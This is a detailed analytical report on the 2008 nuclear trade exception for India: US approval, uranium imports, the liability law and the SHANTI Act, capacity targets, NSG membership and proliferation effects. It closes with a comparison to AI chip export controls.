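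Squassoni explains that the gap between American law and the waiver also worried American companies, which would have to stop exporting after an Indian test while French or Russian competitors might carry on. Congress tried to deal with this in the law that approved the 123 agreement, which made it American policy to try to prevent other countries from supplying India if American exports stop. But in the agreement itself, the United States had promised to bring suppliers together to restore India's fuel supply. The policy and the promise are consistent only if the promise does not apply after a test. The Bush administration had told Congress that it did not, but Singh's government had avoided saying so at home.

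### Approval in Washington

Bush sent the 123 agreement to Congress on 10 September and certified that India had met the Hyde Act's conditions, one of which was declaring its civilian plants to the IAEA. Eight days later an IAEA spokesperson said that India had "not yet" done so. The State Department replied that India had given the agency a copy of its separation plan in July, which satisfied the American law even though it was not the formal declaration the safeguards agreement required.

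The law also called for Congress to consider the agreement for at least 30 days of continuous session. Too few days remained before the elections, so congressional leaders decided to waive the waiting period. Berman, who had been one of the main obstacles, agreed to speed the bill through the House after Rice promised to make a ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to countries outside the NPT her "highest priority" at the next NSG meeting. The House approved the agreement on 27 September by 298 votes to 117.

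Senators Byron Dorgan and Jeff Bingaman proposed an amendment stating that the United States would end nuclear trade with India if it tested a nuclear device. The bill's managers said existing law already made this clear. Richard Lugar, a Republican supporter of the deal, told the Senate that "if India resumes testing, the 123 agreement is over". Senators rejected the amendment by voice vote and passed the bill on 1 October by 86 votes to 13.

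Bush signed the bill on 8 October, and Rice and Mukherjee signed the agreement two days later. It entered into force on 6 December 2008. American companies still could not get export licences until two conditions were met. India's safeguards agreement had to be in force, which happened in May 2009, and the president had to certify that India's list of civilian plants matched the separation plan, which Barack Obama did in February 2010.

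## What has India gained since 2008?

India's clearest gain from the 2008 exception has been imported uranium, which ended the fuel shortage and allowed reactors that had been running at half power to return to full output. Most of the promised foreign reactors have not been built. No American or French plant is under construction, and the only foreign-designed reactors to start up since 2008 are two Russian ones that India agreed to buy in 1988. India has joined three export-control groups, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) still has not admitted it.

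### Uranium from abroad

By December 2008 Russia's Rosatom and France's Areva had signed contracts to supply uranium, and Areva's 300 tonnes arrived in June 2009. Rajasthan 2, which Canada had left unfinished in 1974, became the first of India's pressurised heavy-water reactors to run on imported uranium.

Rajasthan 5 and Kaiga 4 are reactors of the same 220 MWe design. Rajasthan 5, on India's civilian list, started up in November 2009 with Russian fuel. Kaiga 4 had to use Indian uranium because India had kept it outside safeguards. It started up a year later, about 30 months behind schedule, a delay the World Nuclear Association attributes to the uranium shortage.

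The table combines the association's figures for deliveries up to March 2017 with the main contracts.

| Supplier | Main contracts | Delivered by March 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| TVEL, Russia | 2,058 tonnes of fuel pellets (2009) | 2,890 tonnes |
| Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan | 2,100 tonnes (2011); 5,000 tonnes (2015) | 4,310 tonnes |
| Areva, France | 300 tonnes (2008) | 300 tonnes |
| Cameco, Canada | 3,200 tonnes of oxide (2015) | 1,490 tonnes |
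| Navoi, Uzbekistan | 2,000 tonnes of oxide (2014) | None listed |

These figures total around 9,000 tonnes, though they mix finished pellets with uranium concentrate and may count some 2014 deliveries twice. In 2016–17, India imported about seven times as much uranium as it mined in 2015.

By July 2017, the 14 safeguarded reactors were running at their rated capacity on imported uranium, and the other eight were running close to theirs on Indian uranium. Imports helped those eight too, because they no longer had to share India's own uranium with the rest of the fleet. An Indian mill that opened in 2008 also eased the shortage, but Indian mines could not have fuelled all 22 reactors. In 2023 India's reactors generated 47.9 billion kilowatt-hours, about three-quarters of what their roughly 7,400 MWe of grid-connected capacity could have produced at full power all year, even though Tarapur's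 two American reactors were shut for refurbishment.

India is now signing longer contracts. In March 2026 Cameco agreed to supply nearly 22 million pounds of uranium oxide between 2027 and 2035. The contract is worth about US$1.9 billion at market-related prices, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026). That is roughly 940 tonnes of uranium a year, enough for eight 700 MWe PHWRs. India has also signed a contract with Kazatomprom, the world's largest uranium producer, which needed its shareholders' approval because the deal was so large. The deal is worth more than half of Kazatomprom's booked asset value, according to *India Secures Long-Term Uranium Supply* on the investors' website Finviz.

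Australia took much longer to agree to sell uranium. It signed an agreement with India in 2014, but an Australian parliamentary committee wanted sales to wait until India met several conditions, including an independent nuclear regulator and a full separation of civilian and military plants, verified by the IAEA. On 9 July 2026 the two prime ministers signed the arrangement that allows exports. They did not immediately say how much Australia would sell or when (Graham-McLay, 2026, *Australia agrees to sell uranium to India, ending a long stalemate*).

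The Week's *What made Australia finally decide to sell uranium to India?* (2026) credits India's new nuclear law, the SHANTI Act. The act may have helped, because it partly meets one of the committee's conditions by giving India's nuclear regulator a legal basis. But an Indian law cannot provide international verification of the separation. The Week also mentions growing strategic trust between the two countries, which may have mattered as much.

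### Western reactors and the liability law

In 2009 NPCIL, the state nuclear power company, signed preliminary agreements with Areva and two US-based companies, GE Hitachi and Westinghouse. Areva was to build six of its large EPR reactors at Jaitapur, on the west coast, and hoped to have the first two running in 2020 and 2021. The government assigned Kovvada, a site on the east coast, first to GE Hitachi and later to Westinghouse. The World Nuclear Association lists both projects as delayed indefinitely.

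The obstacle companies complained about most was India's law on who pays after a nuclear accident. Countries with nuclear power normally make the operator alone liable, whether or not it was at fault, and require it to carry insurance up to a fixed limit. Lawyers call this channelling. It gives victims one party to claim against and means a company selling a pump does not have to insure against a nuclear disaster.

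India's Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act of 2010 followed this model in most respects. The operator was liable for up to 15 billion rupees (about $285 million), and the government would cover damage beyond that. But section 17(b) let an operator that had paid compensation recover money from a supplier if the supplier's actions had caused the accident. These included supplying substandard services or defective equipment, even if the defect was hidden at delivery. The World Nuclear Association says operators could make such claims for up to 80 years after a plant started.

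Members of parliament debated the law with the Bhopal disaster in mind. In 1984 a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal killed some 15,000 people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the plant, and many people considered the compensation it paid inadequate. Afterwards, many insisted that foreign companies should pay for disasters caused by their faulty equipment. This principle is reasonable and similar to ordinary product-liability law. But Union Carbide, as the plant's majority owner, was closer to a nuclear operator than to a supplier, so the normal international rule would not have shielded a company in its position.

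Suppliers also worried about section 46, which said that the act applied in addition to other laws. They feared that victims could use those laws to sue them separately. The government tried to reassure them without changing the act:

- Rules issued in 2011 limited an operator's claim against a supplier to the operator's own liability or the value of the contract, whichever was less.
- The government later explained that all civil claims had to come under the 2010 act.
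- In 2015 Indian insurers announced a pool of 15 billion rupees to cover operators and suppliers.
- In 2016 India ratified an international convention on nuclear compensation.

Under the 2011 rules, the most an operator could recover from a supplier was small compared with the price of a reactor. But a court could have decided that the act allowed larger claims, and suppliers did not want to take that risk. In September 2015 GE Hitachi said it would not invest in India until its liability law matched the rest of the world's. Indian manufacturers also objected, which contributed to the delays at Kakrapar and Rajasthan.

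Russia was the only foreign supplier to go ahead. Its contracts for the first two Kudankulam reactors had excluded supplier liability. For the next two, it negotiated a higher price and offered $3.5 billion in export loans. The approved cost was 397 billion rupees, roughly twice that of the first pair. The World Nuclear Association attributes the increase to liability, although inflation and the exchange rate must explain some of it.

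### Other obstacles to Western reactors

The French reactors would have been expensive even under a different liability law. Around 2009, India's atomic energy department set a benchmark of $1,600 per kilowatt for imported reactors. By 2013, the government expected the first two at Jaitapur to cost $20 billion, or about $6,000 per kilowatt. At the time, India's own 700 MWe PHWRs were expected to cost about $1,700 per kilowatt. They later went over budget, but not by enough to close the gap.

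The American projects had other problems. No reactor of GE Hitachi's design was operating anywhere, and in 2016 the department ruled out designs that were not already in operation. Both American suppliers needed Japanese technology, but Japan's parliament did not approve a nuclear agreement with India until June 2017. Protests in Gujarat led NPCIL to move Westinghouse's first project to Kovvada, where NPCIL had to start again on land and environmental approvals.

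The liability law is a good explanation for why the talks stalled in the first few years. For Jaitapur, at least, price now looks like the harder problem. Parliament could change the law in a month, but an EPR would still cost more than India wanted to pay.

### The SHANTI Act of December 2025

The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act received presidential assent on 20 December 2025. It replaced both the Atomic Energy Act of 1962 and the 2010 liability law, and ended the government's monopoly on nuclear power generation, according to *Shanti Act Advances Reform, Streamlines and Dilutes Liability* (Sharma, 2026).

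The new act removes section 17(b). The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, a consultancy's briefing on the bill, explains that an operator can now recover money only if a written contract expressly allows it or if someone intended to cause nuclear damage. A supplier that sells defective equipment by mistake therefore owes the operator nothing after an accident unless their contract expressly makes it liable. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, a law firm's guide, calls suppliers' liability under the old law a key reason foreign companies were reluctant to enter the Indian market.

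The act also replaces the single limit on operators' liability with a scale. PRS Legislative Research's *Bill Summary* puts the limits at 1 billion rupees for the smallest plants and 30 billion for the largest. The top limit is double the old one in rupees, but at recent exchange rates it is about $315 million, little more than the old limit was worth when suppliers first objected to the law. The central government still pays for damage above the operator's limit.

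South First, an Indian news site, argues that the act gives suppliers of defective equipment a free pass. It also objects that civil courts can no longer hear cases that the act assigns to the government or to a claims commission. The second objection is more serious for victims, who lose a possible way to seek compensation. Removing section 17(b) does not reduce what victims receive, because that section applied only after the operator had paid them. But it leaves operators, most of them state-owned for now, to pay for suppliers' mistakes, and gives suppliers less financial reason to avoid them.

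With the monopoly gone, private companies and joint ventures can apply to build, own, operate and decommission nuclear plants. NPCIL had already invited Indian industry in 2024 to pay for a fleet of small reactors based on the 220 MWe PHWR. By October 2025, six companies, including Tata Power and Reliance Industries, had responded and identified 16 possible sites.

The government has been slow to put the act into practice. On 23 July 2026 it told parliament that it had granted no private licences because it was still drafting the rules, according to webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026). It published draft rules on 14 August. Under these, according to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026), a single licence would cover a reactor from construction to decommissioning. A foreign design would qualify only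 if the regulator in its country of origin had approved it and a reactor of that design was already operating somewhere. The EPR and Westinghouse's AP1000 should both qualify.

Companies then asked for changes. The American nuclear industry prepared detailed comments, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026). Business Standard's *NTPC suggests four amendments to draft SHANTI rules for nuclear power* (2026) reported in September that NTPC, India's largest power company, wanted faster licensing and fewer restrictions on newly formed companies. The act has removed the suppliers' main legal complaint, but it has not yet led to a contract for an American or French reactor.

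### Capacity against the targets

India had about 4,120 MWe of nuclear capacity when the NSG granted the waiver. By July 2026 it had 8,780 MWe, according to ANI's *India's Nuclear Ambitions* (2026). The table shows where the growth came from.

| Reactors added | Design | Capacity | Status when the NSG acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajasthan 5 and 6, Kaiga 4 | Indian PHWR | 660 MWe | Under construction |
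| Kudankulam 1 and 2 | Russian VVER | 2,000 MWe | Under construction |
| Kakrapar 3 and 4, Rajasthan 7 | Indian PHWR | 2,100 MWe | Government had approved them in 2007 |

Reactors of Indian design account for 58% of the new capacity and reactors of Russian design for 42%. Rajasthan 8 will raise the Indian share to 63% once it enters commercial operation. The additions exceed the net growth by 100 MWe because India no longer counts Rajasthan 1, which closed long ago.

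India had approved or started building every one of these reactors before September 2008. The waiver let India import fuel for some of them, but it has not yet added any reactor beyond those India already planned. Kudankulam 3 could be the first such addition to enter service. It received its first fuel in December 2025, more than two years after its planned commissioning date. Three more Russian reactors are under construction beside it. Even these four are not clearly a result of the waiver, because Russia is helping to build units 3 and 4 "within the scope of" the 1988 agreement. Without the waiver, other suppliers might have challenged that, since the agreement was for two reactors.

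Official targets were much higher. In 2009 NPCIL aimed for 60 GWe by 2032, including 40 GWe from pressurised-water reactors, mostly imported. Officials raised the overall target to 63 GWe in 2011, but in December of that year they told parliament that 27.5 GWe was more realistic. In 2018 they reduced it again, to about 22.5 GWe by 2031. India's present capacity is about 14% of the 63 GWe target, and a little over five years remain.

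Even the reduced target of 22 GWe looks out of reach. Rajasthan 8 and the other reactors under construction would bring India to about 15.4 GWe. Two PHWRs planned at Gorakhpur in northern India, which officials expect to finish by 2031–32, would raise that to 16.8 GWe. To meet the target, India would have to start and finish more than 5 GWe of further reactors in about five years. Its best recent project, Tarapur 3 and 4, took slightly longer than that to build and added only about 1 GWe.

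In February 2025 the government set a new goal of at least 100 GWe by 2047. Starting from 9.48 GWe, including Rajasthan 8, India would need to add about 4.4 GWe a year, equivalent to six 700 MWe PHWRs. That is about 15 times the average of 0.3 GWe a year since 2008, so the government wants private money and foreign reactors as well as larger orders for Indian ones. It has also promised 200 billion rupees to develop at least five small Indian-designed reactors by 2033. Small reactors may attract private buyers, but 100 reactors of 220 MWe each would supply less than a quarter of the goal.

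Nuclear power produced about 2% of India's electricity in 2023. That share would have been smaller without the uranium imports, but India still gets most of its electricity from coal.

### Membership of the export-control groups

India also wanted to help make the rules that had excluded it. In April 2012 it told the UN Security Council that it should join all four main export-control groups. It has joined three: the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods in December 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological weapons in January 2018.

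India applied to join the NSG in May 2016 and was still not a member in late 2026. Like the other three groups, the NSG admits members by consensus, so a single government can keep an applicant out. China belongs to the NSG but not to the other three, which largely explains why India was admitted to those groups but not to the NSG.

China's stated objection is that India has not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). China wants members to agree on criteria for all countries outside the treaty before considering any one of them. Pakistan, China's close partner, applied in the same month as India and is also outside the NPT, so criteria that admitted India might admit Pakistan too. Some other members also had doubts about admitting a country outside the treaty. Members discussed the question in Seoul in June 2016 without reaching a decision, and later meetings have not resolved it.

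India's supporters, including the United States and Japan, can point out that NPT membership is a factor the group considers, not a requirement. They can also cite France, which belonged to the group for years before it joined the treaty. China can answer that the treaty always recognised France as a nuclear-weapon state but does not recognise India as one. The case for India rests more on its export record, but China's demand for general criteria would be reasonable even if China had no interest in protecting Pakistan.

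India can buy uranium and reactors without belonging to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but it has no vote on new rules. India has promised to follow the group's guidelines, yet members did not need its agreement when they restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology in 2011.

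## Did the exception weaken the rules against nuclear weapons?

The exception did more damage to the rules on nuclear trade than to restraint on nuclear weapons. China soon sold Pakistan more reactors without the consent of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the exception for India probably made those sales harder to oppose. But estimates do not clearly show India's arsenal growing faster since the country began importing uranium. There is no sign that any country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty or started a weapons programme because of how suppliers treated India.

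### Fairness to the treaty's members

Most NPT members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and let inspectors check all their nuclear material. In return they expected, among other things, access to civilian nuclear technology. India kept its weapons, chose which plants to open to inspectors, and got much of the same access. The World Nuclear Association's *India, China & NPT* supports the deal but says that in practice it makes India "a sixth nuclear weapons state" alongside the treaty system.

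Mark Hibbs, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2010), reports that some NPT members called the US-India deal a dangerous precedent at the treaty's review conference in May 2010. They worried that exporters would feel free to ignore rules meant to reward NPT membership. The conference's final document urged members to keep their nuclear exports in line with the treaty's article on safeguards. The Congressional Research Service notes that governments still expanded their nuclear trade with India.

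Supporters reply that the NPT requires safeguards only on the nuclear goods that members sell, and India had always been willing to accept those. Suppliers adopted full-scope safeguards as a policy in 1992. A government that joined the treaty in the 1970s or 1980s could see France fuelling Tarapur and the Soviet Union offering India reactors, so it had no reason to think that countries outside the treaty would get no nuclear supplies.

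This reply is weaker for the years after 1995. That year, NPT members made the treaty permanent and agreed that suppliers should require full-scope safeguards for new sales. The 2010 conference reaffirmed this, according to an Arms Control Association report quoted in India TV's *China violates NPT consensus, supplies nuclear reactors to Pakistan*. Countries that had given up their chance to let the treaty expire could fairly expect suppliers to keep to the principle. The exception went back on a political commitment that most of the suppliers had made, though it did not break the treaty.

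### Did imports free Indian uranium for bombs?

India can use imported uranium only in safeguarded plants. But every tonne it imports for a power reactor saves a tonne of Indian uranium, which it can use however it likes. In December 2005, K. Subrahmanyam, a former head of India's National Security Advisory Board, recommended that India label as many reactors as possible as civilian and "conserve our native uranium fuel for weapons grade plutonium production".

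The physicists Zia Mian, A. H. Nayyar, R. Rajaraman and M. V. Ramana estimated how much difference this could make. They published the estimate in a journal article, *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (2006), and in a revised chapter, *Plutonium Production in India and the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal*. They assumed that power reactors would run at 80% of capacity and that Indian ore contained 0.05% uranium.

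| Step in the estimate | Tonnes of uranium a year |
|---|---|
| India's needs in 2006: power reactors 430, CIRUS and Dhruva 35, enrichment 10 | 475 |
| India's production in 2006 | Under 300 |
| Needs of the civilian PHWRs, which India could now meet with imports | 300 |
| Indian production once a planned mine at Nalgonda opened | 450–500 |
| Surplus after 2014, once plants outside safeguards had what they needed | 75–125 |

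India could turn that surplus into weapon-grade plutonium by taking fuel out of a power reactor early. A PHWR normally gets about 7,000 megawatt-days of heat from each tonne of fuel. To make weapon-grade plutonium, operators would remove the fuel after about 1,000, so they would need seven times as much fuel. Each year, a 220 MWe reactor run this way would use 222 tonnes of uranium instead of 32 and make 150–200 kg of weapon-grade plutonium.

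The surplus was too small for that, even if India reused some of the barely spent uranium in its other reactors. Mian and colleagues therefore concluded that India could run one reactor partly in this mode and make 60–100 kg of plutonium a year, enough for 12 to 20 warheads at 5 kg each. They acknowledged that the refuelling machines might not work fast enough. By comparison, Dhruva, the research reactor at Trombay, was making 20–25 kg a year.

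Two of their other findings are less damaging to the deal. They expected the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor (PFBR) to make more weapon-grade plutonium than India could get from the freed uranium, but India would have built that reactor outside safeguards with or without the deal. They also calculated that the separation plan would cut production of unsafeguarded reactor-grade plutonium by about a third.

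Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War*, replied that a shortage of uranium did not limit India's arsenal. India had reserves of 78,000 tonnes, and all its reactors together would need at most about 36,000 tonnes over their remaining lives, even if it used a quarter of the core of each of its eight unsafeguarded reactors to make weapons material. The shortage at the time came from a lack of mines and mills, which India was already fixing. India was also separating only 24–40 kg of weapon-grade plutonium a year, much less than it could have, so it did not seem to want the largest possible arsenal.

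Tellis was too optimistic about the shortage, which got worse for at least two more years, and uranium can't fuel a reactor until it is mined. But the weapons programme needed very little uranium. By the physicists' figures, Dhruva uses about 25 tonnes a year, which India could supply even when its power reactors were running at half power. Imports therefore rescued India's electricity supply, not its existing weapons production. They also made it easier to expand weapons production later, because India would have to give up less electricity to do it.

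### India's plutonium and warheads since 2006

The predicted surplus had barely appeared by 2015. India mined 385 tonnes of uranium that year, and by the physicists' figures its unsafeguarded plants needed about 375.

Reprocessing would have been another obstacle. Fuel removed early contains only about 0.9 kg of plutonium per tonne, so India would have had to reprocess 67–111 tonnes of it to get 60–100 kg. That is most of what it manages to reprocess in a year, and it already needed that capacity to make fuel for the PFBR.

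Since CIRUS closed in 2010, Dhruva has been India's only known source of new weapon-grade plutonium. The table compares the 2006 figures with later estimates from *New Nuclear Notebook* (Kristensen and Norris, 2012), the Federation of American Scientists (2024), and *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

| Date | Warheads | Weapon-grade plutonium |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 40–50 | About 500 kg |
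| 2012 | 80–100 | Not given |
| 2024 | About 172 | Enough for up to 210 warheads |
| January 2026 | About 190 | 560–900 kg |

The arsenal grew by about seven warheads a year between 2006 and 2012, and at about the same rate from 2012 to 2024. The Dhruva reactor alone could supply plutonium for five or six warheads a year, at 4 kg each, and India already had enough for about 100 in 2006, so the growth can be explained without another source of plutonium. If India had made even 60 kg extra each year since 2014, it would now have at least 600 kg more, bringing its stock to nearly double the current central estimate of 730 kg.

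These estimates can't rule out secret production, because analysts work out India's plutonium mainly from what CIRUS and Dhruva could have made. This method would miss plutonium from a power reactor, and no inspectors visit the eight reactors where India could produce it. The warhead count is uncertain too. The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026) reports that the Federation of American Scientists assumes about 4 kg per warhead and thinks India has probably kept some plutonium in reserve. But 190 warheads at 4 kg each would take 760 kg, slightly more than the central estimate of India's entire stock. Either the warheads use less plutonium than assumed, the stock is larger than estimated, or there are fewer warheads. The limits on mining and reprocessing are better evidence, because they don't depend on guesses about Dhruva.

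The physicists were right that imports would give India an option, but India does not appear to have used it, though it might later. The International Panel on Fissile Materials says India reportedly plans a new research reactor at Vizag, on the east coast, with the same power as Dhruva. The reactor would roughly double India's production of weapon-grade plutonium.

India also has a much larger stock of reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards, which Kristensen and Korda put at 11 tonnes, plus or minus 6. They don't count it as directly available for weapons because India intends it for breeder fuel. It could still be used in a bomb, and Perkovich and Chengappa both report that India used plutonium below weapon grade in one of its 1998 tests. The waiver did not create this stock, though the separation plan left it outside safeguards.

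### China's reactors at Chashma

China signed contracts to supply two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan before it joined the NSG in 2004. As a member, it was not supposed to sell Pakistan more reactors, because Pakistan did not accept full-scope safeguards. Pakistan had been asking for two more since 2004. According to Hibbs's 2010 article, China went ahead with them only when American, French, Japanese and Russian companies were preparing to sell to India.

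China did not ask the group for an exemption. NTI, an American non-proliferation organisation, says China tried to bring the sale under a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, signed before China joined the group. Russia had used the same exception, for old contracts, at Kudankulam. But the Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, says China had not previously revealed the 2003 agreement, so other members could not have known what they were accepting when they admitted China.

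The Washington Times (2010) quotes a State Department spokesman as saying that China would need a specific exception like India's if the old agreement did not cover the new reactors. China never got one, but in March 2011 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) approved safeguards for both reactors. China later agreed to supply a larger reactor, apparently also without asking the group.

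It is harder to say whether the waiver caused these sales. An opinion column in Rediff (2013) says that Beijing openly linked them to the exemption for India. The timing is consistent with such a link. Hibbs, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2011), also reports that China accepted the waiver while telling the group that it favoured "non-discrimination". But China had been supplying Pakistan, a close partner, since before the US-India deal, and its legal argument did not rely on the waiver. China would probably have wanted to sell the reactors anyway. The waiver seems to have affected when it sold them, and it weakened American objections because the United States had just obtained an exemption for a partner of its own.

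The sales probably added little to Pakistan's arsenal, because inspectors visit the Chashma reactors and Pakistan makes its weapons plutonium in four other reactors at Khushab. But the sales weakened the 1992 rule, which in 1998 had affected India, Pakistan, Israel and Cuba. Cuba joined the NPT in 2002, the NSG exempted India in 2008, and China then got around the rule for Pakistan, leaving Israel as the only one of the four that could not buy a reactor from any NSG member.

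### An exception for one country, or criteria for all?

Both Pakistan and Israel wanted what India was getting. The United States and the NSG refused Pakistan because of its export record. Israel proposed a dozen general criteria for suppliers to use in deciding who could buy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel’s Nuclear Trade Proposal in the Context of the U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal* (2007). The United States made clear that it would not give Israel the same special treatment as India, The Media Line reported.

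With published criteria, every country outside the NPT would have known what it had to do to qualify. An exception for one named country depends on how much powerful governments want that country as a partner or customer. Robert Einhorn, a former State Department non-proliferation official, made a related criticism in testimony published by CSIS, an American think tank. He argued that the deal gave India "virtually all that they wanted", while the United States' gains were "for the most part, speculative".

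The conditions disarmament campaigners most wanted were that India ratify the treaty banning nuclear tests and stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons, according to Disarming Conflict's *Nuclear non-proliferation concessions and pay-offs*. Many governments also wanted a tougher text. Up to 20 NSG members proposed conditions at the August 2008 meeting, and Dawn's *Nuclear suppliers propose terms for US-India deal* quotes a European diplomat who said there were "proposals on practically every paragraph".

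Suppliers had some bargaining power. Soon after the July 2005 announcement, an Indian official told the BBC, "The truth is, we were desperate", and said that India had enough nuclear fuel only until the end of 2006. But India kept its reactors running at reduced power for two years beyond that date. Singh's government also nearly fell over a deal that required neither a ban on tests nor an end to plutonium production, so India would probably have walked away from a deal that required either.

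The criteria failed because it was easier to get 45 governments to agree on one country than on a rule that could later benefit countries they had not chosen. Including either of the campaigners' conditions would have excluded India, and the United States had started the process in order to admit India. If the criteria had consisted of the promises India made in 2008, Pakistan could have made the same promises. A criterion based on past exports would have separated the two countries, but Israel might then have qualified, which Arab members of the NPT would have strongly resented.

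Three years after the 2008 waiver, Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, still proposed a criteria-based approach to countries outside the NPT in the Carnegie Endowment's *NSG Membership* (2011). China now demands criteria before it will consider India's application to join the group. But India already has access to uranium and reactors, so criteria can no longer influence its behaviour as much as they could have in 2008.

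### The case for the exception

Supporters first point out that India has not spread weapons technology to other countries, whereas Pakistan supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea. Srivastava adds that India passed a law in 2005 to control exports related to weapons of mass destruction. Its controls covered re-exports and "catch-all" cases, in which a government can stop the sale of an unlisted item because of who is buying it. This difference in conduct is a fair reason to treat India differently from Pakistan, but the waiver rewarded a good record that India already had.

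More Indian reactors are now under inspection. By the end of 2014, India had placed all 14 reactors on its civilian list under safeguards. In 2006 Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, welcomed the deal as "a step forward towards universalization of the international safeguards regime". His support matters because the IAEA carries out the inspections, though promoting nuclear power is also part of its job. The inspections achieve less in India than elsewhere. At Narora, for example, they can show that India is not using the reactor's plutonium for weapons, but India can get plutonium for weapons from Dhruva and eight uninspected power reactors.

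India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. The 2008 waiver can't have caused this moratorium, which began ten years earlier, but it may help to keep it in place. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that the 1998 tests proved a fission design and that India's progress on more powerful thermonuclear weapons is highly uncertain. Indian weapon designers therefore have a reason to want more tests. But if India tested now, it could lose imported fuel for 14 reactors, a risk it did not face before 2008. Discouraging tests may be the waiver's most useful effect on weapons, although nobody can measure it.

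Supporters also argue that the full-scope rule achieved very little, since India was never going to accept it and the rule had not prevented the 1998 tests. That is convincing for India, but critics answer that the rule was also meant to warn other countries that they would lose nuclear trade if they chose weapons. After 2008 a government could hope that suppliers would eventually forgive it. But India waited 34 years, and got its exception only because the United States wanted it as a partner against a rising China, which few other governments could count on.

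### Did any country leave the treaty or seek weapons?

The NPT still has 191 parties, according to the World Nuclear Association. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003, two and a half years before Bush and Singh announced their deal. Kristensen and Korda list nine nuclear-armed states in 2026, and all nine had weapons before the waiver. The dispute over Iran's enrichment programme also began before 2005.

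The worst predictions have not come true, but this is only limited evidence that the exception was harmless. Very few countries have ever seriously considered leaving the NPT, and those that did had security reasons much stronger than envy of India's trade terms. A harmful precedent might therefore have had no visible effect on membership in 18 years.

The exception may have had a smaller effect, making governments that felt cheated less willing to accept stricter inspections or new limits on trade. The evidence is mixed. The critics at the 2010 review conference still joined the consensus on its final document, and the suppliers still agreed on their stricter enrichment and reprocessing rule in 2011, although China was going ahead at Chashma at the same time.

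## Can a country denied AI chips follow India's path?

China has followed part of India's path, but few other countries, if any, could. India kept building reactors after 1974 because its natural-uranium, heavy-water designs didn't need enriched fuel. AI has no comparable substitute for frontier compute, the large clusters of advanced chips that train and run the most capable models. A country without them can use older chips, train models more efficiently, use models that others have released, or rent computing. These help, but none fully replaces the advanced chips. India itself is not being denied AI chips.

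### Who can buy advanced AI chips?

American companies design most advanced AI chips, and the United States controls exports of them under its own law. It began in October 2022 by restricting sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's A100, and has changed the rules several times since. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the latest version, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains how it fits with the older controls.

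| Buyer | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies based in countries under a US arms embargo, or in Macau | Licence needed wherever the chips go |
| Data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing to those companies | Licence needed since November 2026 |
| Buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence needed since November 2026, except for American-owned companies |
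| Buyers in other countries on two US security lists, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia | Licence needed again since November 2026 |
| Buyers in most other countries, including India | No licence needed |

More than 20 countries, including China, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, are under the arms embargo, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). China is no longer under a complete ban, because in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips. One condition in the Federal Register limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive.

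EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that the United States granted between December 2025 and May 2026. The entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped", so they don't show that any chips arrived. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that a congressional committee's report on these approvals singled out four Chinese companies, all of which are on the Pentagon's list of alleged military-backed companies. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by mid-November despite having American approval.

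China has also refused chips. *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?*, a paper from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, recounts how Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with American rules. The United States banned the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. Beijing then told ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying it, citing possible backdoors. China's shortage is therefore partly its own choice, as India's heavy water shortage was in the 1980s, when India refused heavy water that came with inspections.

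### India and the AI Diffusion Rule

In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into groups with different access to AI chips. India was in a middle group, below America's closest allies, and could have imported the equivalent of 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. According to Business Today, large cloud companies could have put no more than 7% of their global AI capacity in any one country in this group.

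A column in Business Standard that month described the limits as generous compared with what India was using. Indian firms could have imported up to 1,700 chips a year without special authorisation. The column also explained American caution by citing an Indian company that had reportedly bought 1,100 Nvidia chips in Malaysia and resold them to Russian buyers for $300 million.

The limits soon looked tighter. The head of Yotta Data Services, an Indian data-centre company, told Business Today that India was importing 20,000–25,000 high-end AI chips a year. At that rate, it would import 60,000–75,000 in three years. Some of those chips might not have counted towards the cap, but India also expects its demand to grow many times over.

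India never had to live under the rule. Exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) guidance from 31 May confirmed that companies based in arms-embargoed countries still needed licences, but left other country-based requirements unenforced. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the earlier one.

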